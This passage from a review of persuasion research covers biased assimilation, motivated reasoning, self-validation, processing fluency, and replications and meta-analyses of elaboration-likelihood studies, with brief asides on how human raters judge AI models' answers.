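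Each student read about two made-up studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighboring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method went with which finding. Students first saw a card with only the result, then a description of the method and criticisms of it. They rated each study from −8 to 8.

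| Rating | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well conducted: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well conducted: study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Both groups thought the study that agreed with them was better. Supporters reported that reading the two studies had made them 1.5 points more favorable to the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points less favorable.

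After seeing only the result cards, however, both groups of students reported moving toward whatever each study had found. Their reactions diverged after they read the methods and criticisms, apparently because the extra material gave them more to use in defending their views.

The claim that evidence drove the groups apart is weakened because students estimated how much their own opinions had changed, and because they all read the same mixture of evidence, which left no comparison group. In an appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) report that no replication that measured opinions before and after the reading has found that the groups moved apart. They repeated the procedure with 118 online participants and found the same lopsided ratings and the same self-reported changes.

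Other researchers also found the biased ratings easier to reproduce than the polarization. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and found substantial bias in how people judged essays on controversial issues. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concluded that genuine shifts from a moderate to a more extreme position after mixed evidence are infrequent.

### Slower reading and more objections

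If biased readers think hard, they should spend more time on arguments they dislike and have more to say about them. Taber and Lodge (2006) tested this in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, which reports two experiments with 126 and 136 political science students at Stony Brook University. The students read arguments about gun control and affirmative action taken from interest groups and political parties. The researchers edited the arguments to be similar in length and difficulty.

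Students rated four arguments for a policy and four against it from 0 to 100. They were told to set their feelings aside, and they expected to explain the controversy to other students, which should have encouraged fairness. Even so, they tended to rate arguments on their own side as stronger. The effect was clearest among students who knew most about politics or felt most strongly about the issue, while those who knew least generally showed little or none.

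The computer secretly timed the students. On average, they spent only one or two seconds longer on uncongenial arguments, a difference that just missed significance (p = .068). Students with strong attitudes or a lot of political knowledge spent 25 to 50 percent longer on them. In the second experiment, students also listed their thoughts about four of the arguments. Uncongenial arguments prompted more thoughts than congenial ones, and nearly all of those thoughts were critical.

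By the usual measures, these students were scrutinizing the arguments they disliked. They just didn't extend the same scrutiny to arguments they liked.

In a separate task, students could open eight of sixteen hidden arguments, each labeled with its source. The most knowledgeable students chose sources on their own side 70 to 75 percent of the time. For example, knowledgeable opponents of gun control opened about six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

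Unlike Lord, Ross and Lepper, Taber and Lodge measured attitudes before and after each task, and they found polarization. Among the most knowledgeable third of students who rated arguments on affirmative action, positions were on average 27 percent more extreme afterward. But several of their other results were significant only at the looser 10 percent level. They also had no group that answered the attitude questions twice without seeing any arguments, so they couldn't tell how much positions would have shifted anyway.

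### People usually move toward the evidence

Guess and Coppock made the missing comparison in three experiments by randomly assigning people to see different evidence. They checked whether anyone's opinion moved against the evidence, which they call backlash.

In the first, a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans took part shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Some saw graphs from a fictitious study showing that gun laws reduced deaths and injuries, some saw graphs showing that gun laws increased them, and others saw no graphs. The graphs had little effect on most measures. The clearest change was among supporters of stricter laws, whose support fell by about 7 percentage points after they saw the evidence against their position.

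In the second experiment, 1,169 online participants watched videos about the minimum wage. Compared with people who saw one video on each side, opponents of an increase proposed a minimum wage about $0.60 higher after two favorable videos. Supporters proposed one about $1.70 lower after two unfavorable videos.

The third, with 686 participants (*Errata* corrects the published total of 683), reused the death penalty materials but gave people different combinations of favorable, unfavorable and inconclusive studies. Going from two unfavorable studies to two favorable ones raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents. Their attitudes toward the death penalty itself moved less, by about .7 points among supporters and .2 among opponents.

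Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 of them were statistically significant. Guess and Coppock also repeated the main analyses by party or ideology, by how extreme people's views were and, for gun control, by how important the issue was to them. They found no convincing backlash.

They acknowledge that an average can't rule out backlash in a few individuals. Their participants also couldn't choose what to read and weren't arguing with anyone. In a heated dispute, people may distrust whatever the other side presents.

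Still, the experiments contradict the usual reading of the 1979 study. In the third experiment, people thought poorly of an unwelcome study but shifted somewhat toward its conclusion.

### Why a lopsided rating doesn't prove bias

Someone with good reason to believe a claim also has good reason to doubt a study that contradicts it. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) developed this objection in *Thinking Clearly about Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning*. Political opponents differ both in what they would like to be true and in what they already believe, so either could explain why they judge the same evidence differently.

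An invented example shows how much prior belief alone can affect a reader's judgment. Suppose that 80 percent of traffic studies are sound, that a sound study reaches the right conclusion 90 percent of the time, and that a flawed one does so half the time. A new study concludes that speed cameras don't work. The table applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to three readers who have no stake in the answer.

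| Reader's confidence that cameras work | Chance she should now give that the study is sound | Her new confidence that cameras work |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 66% |
| 50% | 80% | 18% |
| 10% | 87% | 2% |

The reader who believed in cameras rates the study much lower than the other readers do, yet her confidence falls from 90 to 66 percent. Guess and Coppock found the same combination of skeptical ratings and movement toward the evidence, which can occur without any motive to favor one side.

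The same rule doesn't explain polarization so easily. If an equally reliable study then found that cameras do work, the two results would cancel out and each reader would return to her original opinion. But Guess and Coppock point out that, with more complicated assumptions about how people interpret evidence, Bayesian reasoning can fit a wide range of results, including backlash. Researchers can't conclude from a pattern of opinions that people reasoned well unless they know how reliable each person thought the evidence was.

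Taber and Lodge acknowledge that it can be reasonable to trust a carefully formed opinion over new arguments, especially when those arguments come from political opponents with an agenda. But they add that people who distort every new fact to fit their opinion, or who avoid unwelcome facts, can no longer learn from the world. The students' choice of six friendly sources out of eight is harder to excuse than a low rating of an opposing argument, because they had agreed to prepare a fair explanation of both sides.

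### Are skilled reasoners more biased?

If people use their reasoning ability to defend what they already believe, skilled reasoners may be the most biased. Kahan and colleagues tested this with a representative sample of 1,111 Americans, who completed a scale of political beliefs, a test of numeracy (skill with numbers) and a math problem with data that either agreed or conflicted with their political beliefs. According to Mark Brandt's summary, people misread the data when it conflicted with their beliefs, mainly if they were good at math. Kahan called this effect motivated numeracy.

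Ballarini and Sloman reported failing to replicate Kahan's finding. Brandt, writing on the website of Kahan's research project, argues that their study couldn't settle the question because it had only 66 students, 1 percent of them conservative, and each solved several problems, whereas Kahan's participants each solved one. Ballarini and Sloman did find that highly numerate people were more likely to revise their interpretation when shown a competing one, which suggests that skill can also help people correct a mistake.

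A more serious challenge comes from a larger study, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand's *No Association between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample* (2023). The original finding rests on an interaction, which takes many participants to estimate well, so a large sample that shows no such pattern should count heavily against it.

Taber and Lodge's results seem to support the idea that skill increases bias, but their test measured political knowledge, not reasoning. Knowledgeable students had probably met many of the arguments before and had reasons ready for rejecting some. They may have been biased, or they may have been more like the traffic engineer, and the results fit either explanation.

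### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers would have to assign the motive at random. They could choose an unfamiliar question, such as whether a new road surface reduces braking distance, and give everyone the same background information. Before all participants read the same study, some would be told that they would earn a bonus if the surface works, others that they would earn one if it doesn't, and the rest that they would be paid only for an accurate answer. Random assignment would make the groups' prior knowledge equal on average, so any difference in their conclusions would come from the motive.

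To test for an ability bias, the researchers could drop the bonuses and give some participants background facts that favor one side. Stating how often such studies are right would also let them calculate how much a reasonable person should change their mind and compare that with how much participants do.

Chen and colleagues used stories to prompt randomly chosen participants to get along with a discussion partner. Their result suggests that a motive can bias careful thinking without any difference in prior knowledge. But the participants had little reason to care about the issue, so the study doesn't show how strong this bias is when people have real interests at stake.

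### When more effort helps

Valli and Nai (2022), in *Let Me Think about It*, asked 528 Americans for their opinion of a quota for female congressional candidates and then showed them a message arguing against that opinion. The researchers measured eight ways of resisting the message, such as looking for flaws, distrusting the speaker and recalling reasons for one's own view. People who put more overall effort into resisting held on to their opinions more, especially when they thought carefully about the message. No single strategy accounted for this. Participants chose how to respond, so the study can't establish that the effort protected their opinions.

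This fits other evidence that extra thought amplifies the knowledge and motives people already have. More thought helps when people's mistakes come from inattention and they know enough to notice them, as in Bago and colleagues' headline experiment. It helps less when people already want a particular answer or know the arguments for only one side.

For the same reason, a long reading time doesn't show that a rater judged an AI model's answer fairly. A rater who has already decided which of two answers is right may spend most of that time finding faults in the rationale for the other.

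## Ease of reading and confidence in one's own thoughts

Two people can have the same thoughts about a leaflet and still reach different opinions. Suppose both notice that its plan for a new swimming pool leaves out the heating cost. One is sure she read the budget correctly, so she turns against the plan. The other suspects he missed a line, and the objection hardly affects his view. Psychologists use the term thought confidence for how sure people are of their own thoughts, and self-validation for the effect of that confidence on attitudes.

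Thought confidence is a person's confidence in the thoughts they already have, and it affects how much those thoughts count. It differs from the confidence in Chaiken's sufficiency principle, which concerns the judgment as a whole and affects whether a person keeps reading.

### Why confidence can help or hurt a message

Petty, Briñol and Tormala (2002) introduced the idea in four studies. In some of this work, they asked people how confident they were in their thoughts about a message. Confident people's thoughts matched their attitudes more closely. But confident people may also know more about the issue, so the researchers also changed confidence directly. After reading a message and listing their thoughts, some people recalled times when they had felt confident and others recalled times when they had felt doubt.

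These memories had nothing to do with the message, but the feeling carried over to the thoughts people had just listed. Confidence increased agreement when strong arguments had produced mostly favorable thoughts and reduced it when weak arguments had produced mostly unfavorable ones. Briñol, Petty and colleagues (2023) report in *Self-Validation Theory* that people in the fourth study relied more on their thoughts after learning that others like them agreed.

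This finding complicates the usual measure of scrutiny, the gap in persuasion between strong and weak arguments, because more confidence in the same thoughts also widens that gap. The strength of the link between thoughts and attitudes can't separate scrutiny from confidence either, because it grows with both. In the experiments on the falling voice, the better evidence of extra scrutiny is therefore that a larger share of listeners' thoughts were about the message.

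Changing people's confidence after they have finished reading avoids much of this problem, since they have already had most of their thoughts.

### When confidence matters

In *Self-validation theory*, Briñol and Petty (2021) restated the idea as a general theory with six postulates. A thought influences judgment and action more when a person sees it as more valid. That can happen because the thought seems true (cognitive validation) or because the person feels good about it (affective validation). The theory concerns perceived validity, so it also applies to false thoughts that seem valid.

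Briñol and colleagues apply the theory to goals and beliefs as well as to thoughts about messages. In one study they describe, CrossFit athletes recorded either positive or negative statements about themselves. They then listened to the recordings while nodding or shaking their heads, on the assumption that nodding makes people more confident in their thoughts. Nodding improved their jumping and lifting when the statements were positive and worsened both when they were negative.

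The effect requires a fair amount of thinking. People must have thoughts and, as Briñol and colleagues explain, enough motivation and ability to consider whether those thoughts are valid. The 2002 studies found the effect mainly in situations that encouraged people to think. Someone who skims a message and relies on the author's job title has few thoughts that confidence could strengthen.

The timing of confidence also matters. In a 2007 study by Briñol and others, students played a boss or an employee, which made them feel more or less powerful. Students who felt powerful before reading a message scrutinized it less, apparently because they were already sure of their own views. Those who felt powerful after reading it relied more on the thoughts they had just had, so the quality of the arguments affected them more.

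Mood follows a similar pattern. Like Schwarz and his colleagues, Briñol, Petty and Barden (2007) found that when mood changed only after the message, happy people responded more to argument quality than sad people did. Briñol and his colleagues attributed this to happy people's greater confidence in their own thoughts, whereas Schwarz and his colleagues had suggested that happy people relied on a general impression. Confidence can also explain why happy participants who had only counted the arguments did not distinguish strong from weak ones, because they probably had few evaluative thoughts to trust.

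Confidence doesn't always push people toward one side. Durso, Briñol and Petty (2016) had people read about an employee and decide whether to promote or fire him. When his record was all good or all bad, people who felt powerful decided faster than people who felt less powerful. When it was mixed, they decided more slowly, presumably because they had more confidence in their conflicting thoughts.

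Most of this evidence comes from the researchers who developed the theory and their collaborators. The 2023 review covers studies guided by the theory, which Briñol and colleagues selected partly for having the right design. It shows how widely the theory might apply but can't show how often its predictions fail. The theory does make a risky prediction, though, that the same boost in confidence will have opposite effects on people with favorable and unfavorable thoughts. A variable that merely made people more agreeable wouldn't have opposite effects on the two groups.

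### Learning that the source is an expert

A credible source usually makes a message more persuasive, but it may have the opposite effect when readers learn of the source after finding the arguments weak. Suppose a reader carefully examines an anonymous proposal, finds many flaws, and then learns that a leading expert wrote it. She may trust her criticisms more, because the information she criticized came from someone who should know the facts and she has no reason to think a better case exists.

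Tormala, Briñol and Petty (2006), in *When credibility attacks*, tested this in two experiments by naming the source only after people had read the message. When people's thoughts were mostly favorable, for instance because the arguments were strong, a credible source made their attitudes more favorable than a less credible one did. When their thoughts were mostly unfavorable, the credible source made their attitudes less favorable. This is hard to explain if credibility is only a cue, because a cue should help a weak message too.

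A credible source doesn't make everyone more confident in their thoughts, however. When a message opposes readers' views, they may want to reject it, and a dubious source gives them a reason to. In later experiments with weak arguments against people's existing views, people trusted their unfavorable thoughts more when the source was less credible.

People can also become more confident in their thoughts about information because it fits a stereotype. Clark and colleagues (2009) showed people a child's good or bad results on an intelligence test, then told them whether the child came from a richer or a poorer family. People were more confident in their thoughts about a bad result when the family was poor and about a good result when it was rich. They then relied more on those thoughts in judging the child's intelligence, even though the family's income was no evidence that they had interpreted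 the test correctly.

### Ease as a sign of truth

Thoughts that come to mind easily also seem more valid. In a 1991 experiment by Schwarz and others, people recalled either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively. Those who recalled twelve had more evidence of their assertiveness but rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because finding so many examples had been hard. According to Briñol and colleagues, ease has this effect partly by making people more confident in what they recall.

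Uninvolved readers find a message more convincing when it lists more arguments, but people who have to come up with the reasons themselves notice the effort. A tenth reason that takes a minute to find can make them doubt the other nine.

Ease of reading, or processing fluency, can affect belief in a similar way. Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as if they were guessing, and the easy ones significantly more often. The color had no bearing on whether a statement was true, but the participants probably knew little about Osorno, and the ease of reading gave them a vague feeling that the statement was right.

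Repetition makes statements more believable partly through the same feeling, because people read familiar statements more easily. In 1977 Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had students rate the truth of 60 plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. The average rating of statements that appeared every time rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of new statements hardly changed. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition increased belief even in statements that contradicted facts the participants knew.

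People may learn to trust ease as they learn other heuristics. True statements tend to come up more often than any particular false one, so familiarity is usually a reasonable sign of truth. After Unkelbach (2007) gave people practice trials in which the easy-to-read statements were mostly false, they tended to judge new easy-to-read statements false. Briñol, Petty and Tormala (2006) likewise changed the effect of ease on thought confidence by telling some people that ease was a bad sign. People can therefore learn to interpret ease differently, although most take it as a good sign by default.

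Like length or a confident voice, ease of reading can affect people in several ways. Readers can take it as a sign that a message is true or that it needs no closer attention, or it can make them trust their own thoughts about the message. The table shows how each effect would change agreement with an easy-to-read message, compared with a slightly harder-to-read version.

| Role of ease | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
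|---|---|---|
| Cue to truth | More agreement | More agreement |
| Signal to stop thinking | Less agreement | More agreement |
| Source of thought confidence | More agreement | Less agreement |

An experiment that uses only strong arguments can't distinguish the first role from the third, and one that uses only weak arguments can't distinguish the first from the second. Researchers also have to make sure that everyone can understand the message. If the harder version keeps people from evaluating the arguments, the easier version will improve their scrutiny and produce the pattern in the last row without any change in confidence.

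Smooth prose might therefore help a weak message by reassuring readers who haven't noticed its flaws, or hurt it by making readers who have noticed them surer of their objections.

### Does hard-to-read type make people reason better?

If people take ease of reading as a sign that they can stop thinking, making a text slightly harder to read might make them think more. Changing the font could then get hurried readers to judge carefully.

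The best-known evidence came from Alter and colleagues (2007), who gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short math problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Ninety percent of the students who read the problems in a clear font got at least one wrong, compared with 35 percent of those who read them in a small, gray font. Other experiments in the paper suggested that difficulty made people rely less on peripheral cues and improved their logical reasoning.

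Song and Schwarz (2008) asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many people answer "two," although the Ark was Noah's. When the font was easy to read, 88 percent missed the error, compared with 53 percent when it was hard to read.

Meyer and colleagues (2015) then combined the original math experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it, with more than 7,000 participants in all. The font made no difference to how many problems people solved. An earlier study had suggested that hard-to-read type might help only the most able people, so Meyer and colleagues checked whether the effect depended on ability, the setting, or how participants saw the problems. They found no benefit under any of these conditions.

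The result is convincing for the math problems, because the original estimate came from two groups of about 20 students each. It doesn't directly test the Moses question or the use of cues in persuasion. But the findings on both also came from small experiments and relied on the same idea, that difficult type prompts careful reasoning, and there is now little reason to expect that it does.

Hard-to-read type slowed people down slightly, but they apparently spent the extra time reading the words rather than questioning their first answer. Reading time can thus increase without any increase in scrutiny, which is a problem for researchers who use it to measure how carefully people read.

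The failure also doesn't undermine Reber and Schwarz's finding, because people can take ease of reading as a sign of truth even if hard-to-read text doesn't make them reason better.

### Thinking hard and believing one has thought hard

People can also misjudge how much they have thought about something. Barden and Petty (2008) found that people were more certain of their attitudes when they believed they had thought hard, apparently because they assumed that careful thought leads to sound opinions. Lindenberger (2025) reports in *Thinking Hard or Hardly Thinking?* that Barden and Petty's measures of actual and perceived thinking correlated only moderately, between .30 and .57. Even at .57, one measure accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other.

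Lindenberger, in a master's thesis at Queen's University in Ontario, asked whether perceived thinking alone makes people harder to persuade. He expected actual thinking to give people better counterarguments and perceived thinking to motivate them to use those counterarguments. For the first study, he chose the legalization of cannabis in Canada as the topic, which students already tended to favor, and analyzed 180 participants' answers.

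Everyone read a strong message for legalization. Two of the three groups had to keep a complicated abstract picture in mind while reading, which was supposed to limit their thinking. All three groups then took a ten-question quiz on the message. Whatever their scores, Lindenberger told one distracted group that they had answered two more questions correctly than the average student, which suggested that they had thought deeply. He told the other that they had answered two fewer. The undistracted group received no feedback. Later, everyone read a message against legalization.

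If believing you have thought hard is enough to strengthen an attitude, the first distracted group should have resisted the second message better than the other distracted group. But Lindenberger found no clear differences among the three groups. In the second study, he varied actual and perceived thinking separately, creating four groups. Perceived thinking had only marginal effects on attitudes and intentions, in the opposite direction from what he predicted.

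These results also fit poorly with the elaboration likelihood model, which predicts that actual scrutiny makes attitudes more resistant. But Lindenberger acknowledges that his manipulations may have been too weak. The feedback was also about memory, and people may not think that remembering a message means having thought hard about it. In the 1981 exam experiment, recall was a poor indicator of scrutiny.

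Barden and Petty's finding about certainty may still be right, since people can feel sure of an opinion and still give it up when challenged. Lindenberger's studies mainly weaken the further claim that feeling thoughtful makes an attitude harder to change.

The modest correlations matter more for anyone who collects judgments. When a rater says she considered an AI model's rationale carefully, she is reporting her impression of her own effort. How easy the text was to read, or being told she did well, may have shaped that impression. To find out whether she scrutinized the arguments, researchers would have to check whether her scores change when the arguments get worse.

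## Replications and meta-analyses

The experiments on relevance and need for cognition mostly had ten to twenty people in each condition. Experiments that small can suggest that an effect exists, but they estimate its size poorly. To get better estimates, some researchers have combined many experiments in a meta-analysis, which averages the results and gives larger studies more weight. Others have repeated a single experiment with far more people. Both methods can show how much the gap between strong and weak arguments widens when people have a reason to think, or when they enjoy thinking.

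### Topics that matter to the audience

Stiff's 1985 doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University, *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, was an early attempt to combine the evidence. It led to a 1986 journal article with the same title. Stiff found 29 publications with experiments that compared messages with more and less supporting information. He dropped ten, including a 1933 study of hour-long lectures on China whose effect was more than three times the average. From the other 19 he calculated 31 correlations between the amount of supporting information and agreement with the message, which averaged .20.

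Few of these experiments had varied involvement, so Stiff asked five doctoral students to rate how involving each topic would have been for college students at the time. Stiff then used the ratings to sort most of the results.

| Involvement | Number of estimates | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | .12 |
| Moderate | 14 | .18 |
| High | 11 | .30 |

At a correlation of .12, supporting information accounts for a little over 1 percent of the variation in attitudes, and at .30 it accounts for 9 percent. Both models predict this trend, but it is only a loose test of them, because "supporting information" usually meant that a message cited evidence, gave more arguments or used specific data, and only a few of the experiments varied argument quality. Topics that the raters found involving may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to involvement. Stiff used the same raters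 to measure how much students knew about each topic, and this made no difference to the effect of supporting information.

Stiff also used his findings to criticize the elaboration likelihood model, which he took to claim that people process either arguments or cues but never both. He cited attention experiments in which people handled two streams of information at once. He preferred Daniel Kahneman's theory that mental capacity grows with the demands on it, up to a limit. On this view, moderately involved people can attend to both the arguments and the source, and only highly involved people have to concentrate on the arguments. The source's credibility should then matter most at moderate involvement, and Stiff found that it did.

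Petty and three colleagues published a reply in 1987. Their 1986 model already allows arguments and cues to work together, which answers part of the criticism. The credibility curve is harder to reconcile with the model, because a simple cue should have the most influence on the least involved people. A credible source may persuade moderately involved people to read more closely, but then its effect should depend on argument quality. Stiff broke his credibility results down by involvement and knowledge, not by argument quality. He had also collected his studies to examine supporting information, and he acknowledged that a stricter test would need all the research on credibility.

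### Three kinds of involvement

In *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, Johnson and Eagly (1989) argued that researchers had been using "involvement" to mean three different things. Involvement is value-relevant when an issue touches a person's enduring values, as abortion often does; outcome-relevant when the issue affects something the person hopes to achieve fairly soon, such as a degree; and impression-relevant when the person expects others to judge the opinion they express. Under this scheme, the 1981 exam experiment varied outcome relevance, and Chaiken's first experiment, in which students expected to discuss the topic, varied impression relevance.

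Johnson and Eagly combined 38 studies and expressed each result as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the average attitudes of involved and uninvolved people divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). In the table, a positive d means the message persuaded involved people more, and a negative d means it persuaded them less.

| Type of involvement | Studies | Overall | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
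|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-relevant | 15 | −.48 | −.28 | −.58 |
| Outcome-relevant | 20 | .02 | .31 | −.26 |
| Impression-relevant | 5 | −.17 | −.17 | −.17 |

(Two studies varied two types and appear twice.)

Only the second row looks like the pattern in the exam experiment. Outcome relevance had no overall effect because it made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. These effects are modest. With a d of .31, a randomly chosen involved reader of a strong message would agree with it more than a randomly chosen uninvolved reader about 59 percent of the time.

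People whose values were at stake resisted even strong arguments. Petty and Cacioppo had written in 1986 that their predictions might fail for issues closely tied to a person's central values. They regarded involvement in such issues as an extreme case of ordinary involvement, while Johnson and Eagly considered it a different kind. In 1990 Petty and Cacioppo published a reply arguing for a single concept of involvement, and Johnson and Eagly defended their distinction in a rejoinder.

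The dispute is hard to settle with these studies because of how researchers measured value relevance. Ten of the fifteen studies sorted people by their own answers, such as how important they considered the issue or how many positions on it they found unacceptable. Three used different topics for the high- and low-involvement groups, and only two tried to create the link between an issue and people's values experimentally. People who care deeply about an issue usually know more about it and have more objections ready, so knowledge could explain their resistance. Johnson and Eagly conceded that such differences had probably affected some studies, but replied that the studies had used several methods, each with its own possible flaws, so no single flaw could explain all the results. That makes a simple artifact less likely, but knowledge could have increased with involvement under more than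 one of these methods.

Telling people that a decision will affect them may help them distinguish strong arguments from weak ones, but reminding them that their principles are at stake may only make them harder to persuade.

### Results that depended on the laboratory

Johnson and Eagly also noticed that the results of outcome relevance studies differed by research group. Petty, Cacioppo and their colleagues had obtained the predicted results, while other researchers had found them more weakly or not at all. The exception was Michael Leippe, who had also earned his doctorate at Ohio State University in the late 1970s and had found even larger effects. Johnson and Eagly therefore grouped his study with those of Petty, Cacioppo and their colleagues under the label "the Ohio State researchers," adding that the label didn't imply that the university caused the difference.

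In the Ohio State studies, the stronger the arguments, the more involvement increased persuasion. In the other studies, argument strength didn't predict the effect of involvement, and the average effect was not significantly different from zero for either strong or weak arguments. Moving Leippe's study to the other group or leaving it out made essentially no difference.

One explanation is that the Ohio State researchers wrote better strong messages and worse weak ones. Johnson and Eagly tested this by having 182 undergraduates rate arguments from the studies on a 15-point scale. The contrast between strong and weak arguments was about the same in the Ohio State studies as in the others. Johnson and Eagly also considered whether the other researchers had chosen topics that students knew more about. But 15 of the 20 studies used unfamiliar topics, and the other five were split almost evenly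 between the two groups.

Two other explanations remained possible. The Ohio State researchers may have been better at making students feel that an issue affected them, but 40 percent of the studies had no suitable check on this. The Ohio State group may also have been less likely to publish weak results than researchers with no commitment to the theory.

Knowledge may still explain some individual failures. One study, on essay exams, found the reverse of the predicted effect with strong arguments. Johnson and Eagly suggested that students' extensive experience with such exams may have outweighed any argument. In *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation that Eagly supervised, relevance had its predicted effect only among people who knew little about the topic, which fits that suggestion.

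Johnson and Eagly acknowledged that they weren't testing the elaboration likelihood model. Petty and Cacioppo cared more about how much argument quality matters at each level of involvement, whereas Johnson and Eagly had calculated how much involvement matters at each level of argument quality. This doesn't get the model out of trouble, because both calculations contain the same interaction. If involvement raises agreement with strong arguments by .31 and lowers agreement with weak ones by .26, it widens the gap between them by .57. (The sum is approximate, because the strong and weak figures come from partly different studies.)

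The most recent of these meta-analyses of argument quality is more favorable. According to Simply Psychology, Christopher Carpenter's 2015 analysis of 134 effects broadly confirmed the prediction that argument quality matters more when people are thinking carefully. That is many more effects than Johnson and Eagly had for outcome relevance, but the larger number doesn't remove the worry about selective publication, because unpublished failures would still be missing.

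### When a credible source matters

Both models also predict that a credible source will have more influence on people who are less able or less motivated to think. *Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) tested this with 54 data sets from 18 reports. It included only studies that measured attitudes at least twice after the message, to see whether the effect lasted.

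In one meta-analysis of source credibility, researchers judged from the topic whether people were likely to have an opinion already, assuming, for example, that they had opinions about gun control but not about a fictitious product. They compared studies by how much people knew about the topic, whether they received the message more than once, and whether it affected their goals. Limited ability and motivation increased the influence of a credible source only when people had no prior attitude and couldn't easily form one from the message. In those cases the influence faded quickly, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts for attitudes based on a cue.

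This considerably narrows the prediction about cues. The razor, the answering machine and the Scann-X scanner were fictitious, so people could have had no opinion of them, and experiments like these may exaggerate how often people rely on a source in everyday life. However, Kumkale and colleagues had to infer people's opinions and knowledge from the topics. About three quarters of their samples read messages with little relevance to their immediate goals, so the meta-analysis has less evidence on highly motivated people than on everyone else.

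### The need-for-cognition experiment, repeated

In a 1983 experiment, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris compared students who scored in the top and bottom thirds on the need for cognition scale, and found a large interaction between need for cognition and argument quality. The interaction accounted for 17 percent of the variation in students' ratings once the other effects were set aside.

Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated this experiment along with nine other tests in psychology. They mainly wanted to find out whether results change over the academic semester, as many researchers believe, so twenty universities in the United States and Canada ran the same procedure from August to December. Before collecting data, the team asked the original researchers for materials and advice. Students read strong or weak arguments for a comprehensive exam at their own university,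 answered five questions about the article, and completed a short need for cognition scale at the end of the session.

Among 2,365 students, strong arguments got better ratings than weak ones (F = 79.9). The prediction being tested was that this gap would be larger for students with a high need for cognition than for those with a low one. It was not (F = .13, p = .72), and the interaction was not significant at any of the twenty universities. FORRT's atlas classes the outcome as "mixed," presumably because argument quality itself had an effect.

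Ebersole and colleagues considered several reasons for the failure:

- They had used six of the scale's items to save time, and the short version was less reliable than the original 34-item scale (.67 against .87, where 1 is perfect). That would make a real interaction look about a quarter smaller, which isn't enough to hide a large one.
- The original experiment had compared extreme groups. When they analyzed only the top and bottom thirds, the interaction was still not significant (p = .29).
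- Argument quality had a much smaller effect than in 1983, accounting for 3 percent of the variation in ratings instead of 59 percent. With so small a gap overall, there may have been little for need for cognition to widen. However, universities with a larger gap tended to show a weaker interaction.

The last comparison involved only twenty universities, and its result could have been chance (p = .087). The small effect of argument quality remains the most puzzling part of the replication. Students rated their own attention at 4.1 out of 5 on average, but people are poor judges of how hard they have thought. The topic, an exam at the students' own university, may also have been relevant enough that students low in need for cognition read the arguments about as well as those high in it.

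### A revised procedure and nine more sites

Petty and Cacioppo (2016) argued that the methods of the Many Labs 3 replication had affected its results in predictable ways, and used earlier research to identify its possible shortcomings. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) tested some of these objections by using both the Many Labs 3 procedure and a revised one. They found the predicted interaction only with the revised procedure.

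Testing a revised procedure is a better response to a failed replication than arguing about what might have gone wrong, because the revised procedure could have failed too. In *Holding replication studies to mainstream standards of evidence*, Wegener and Fabrigar (2018) argue that a replication teaches us little if several explanations fit its result, for instance because a questionnaire doesn't measure the same thing in the new sample as in the old one. They think replicators should test those explanations, as researchers have to when they report a new effect. The same standard applies to people defending the original finding.

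In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole and a team that partly overlapped with the Many Labs 3 team repeated the study by Luttrell and colleagues at nine sites with 1,219 participants. With the revised procedure, need for cognition again increased the effect of argument quality (p < .001), though much less than Luttrell and colleagues had found. The difference between the revised procedure and the Many Labs 3 procedure was not significant (p = .135), so the team could not confirm that the revised one worked better. They still recommended it for future research, with large samples.

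### How small the effect is

In the nine-site study, the interaction had an estimated f² of .025 (95 percent confidence interval .006 to .056). This measure is the variation an effect explains divided by the variation left unexplained, so the interaction accounts for about 2.5 percent of the variation that the other factors do not explain.

If half of the participants read strong arguments and half read weak ones, an f² of .025 means that the gap in persuasion between the two groups is about .6 standard deviations wider among people one standard deviation above the average need for cognition than among people one below it.

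Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that exists. To reach that when testing one interaction at the 5 percent threshold, an experiment needs roughly 7.85 ÷ f² participants. The table shows this calculation and the previous one for the main estimates.

| Estimate | f² | Extra gap for high scorers, in standard deviations | People needed for 80 percent power |
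|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 experiment | .205 | 1.8 | About 40 |
| Nine sites, upper end | .056 | .9 | About 140 |
| Nine sites, best estimate | .025 | .6 | About 315 |
| Nine sites, lower end | .006 | .3 | About 1,300 |
| Many Labs 3, upper end | .002 | .2 | About 3,900 |

(The 1983 row compares the top and bottom thirds of the scale, which are about as far apart as the groups in the other rows.)

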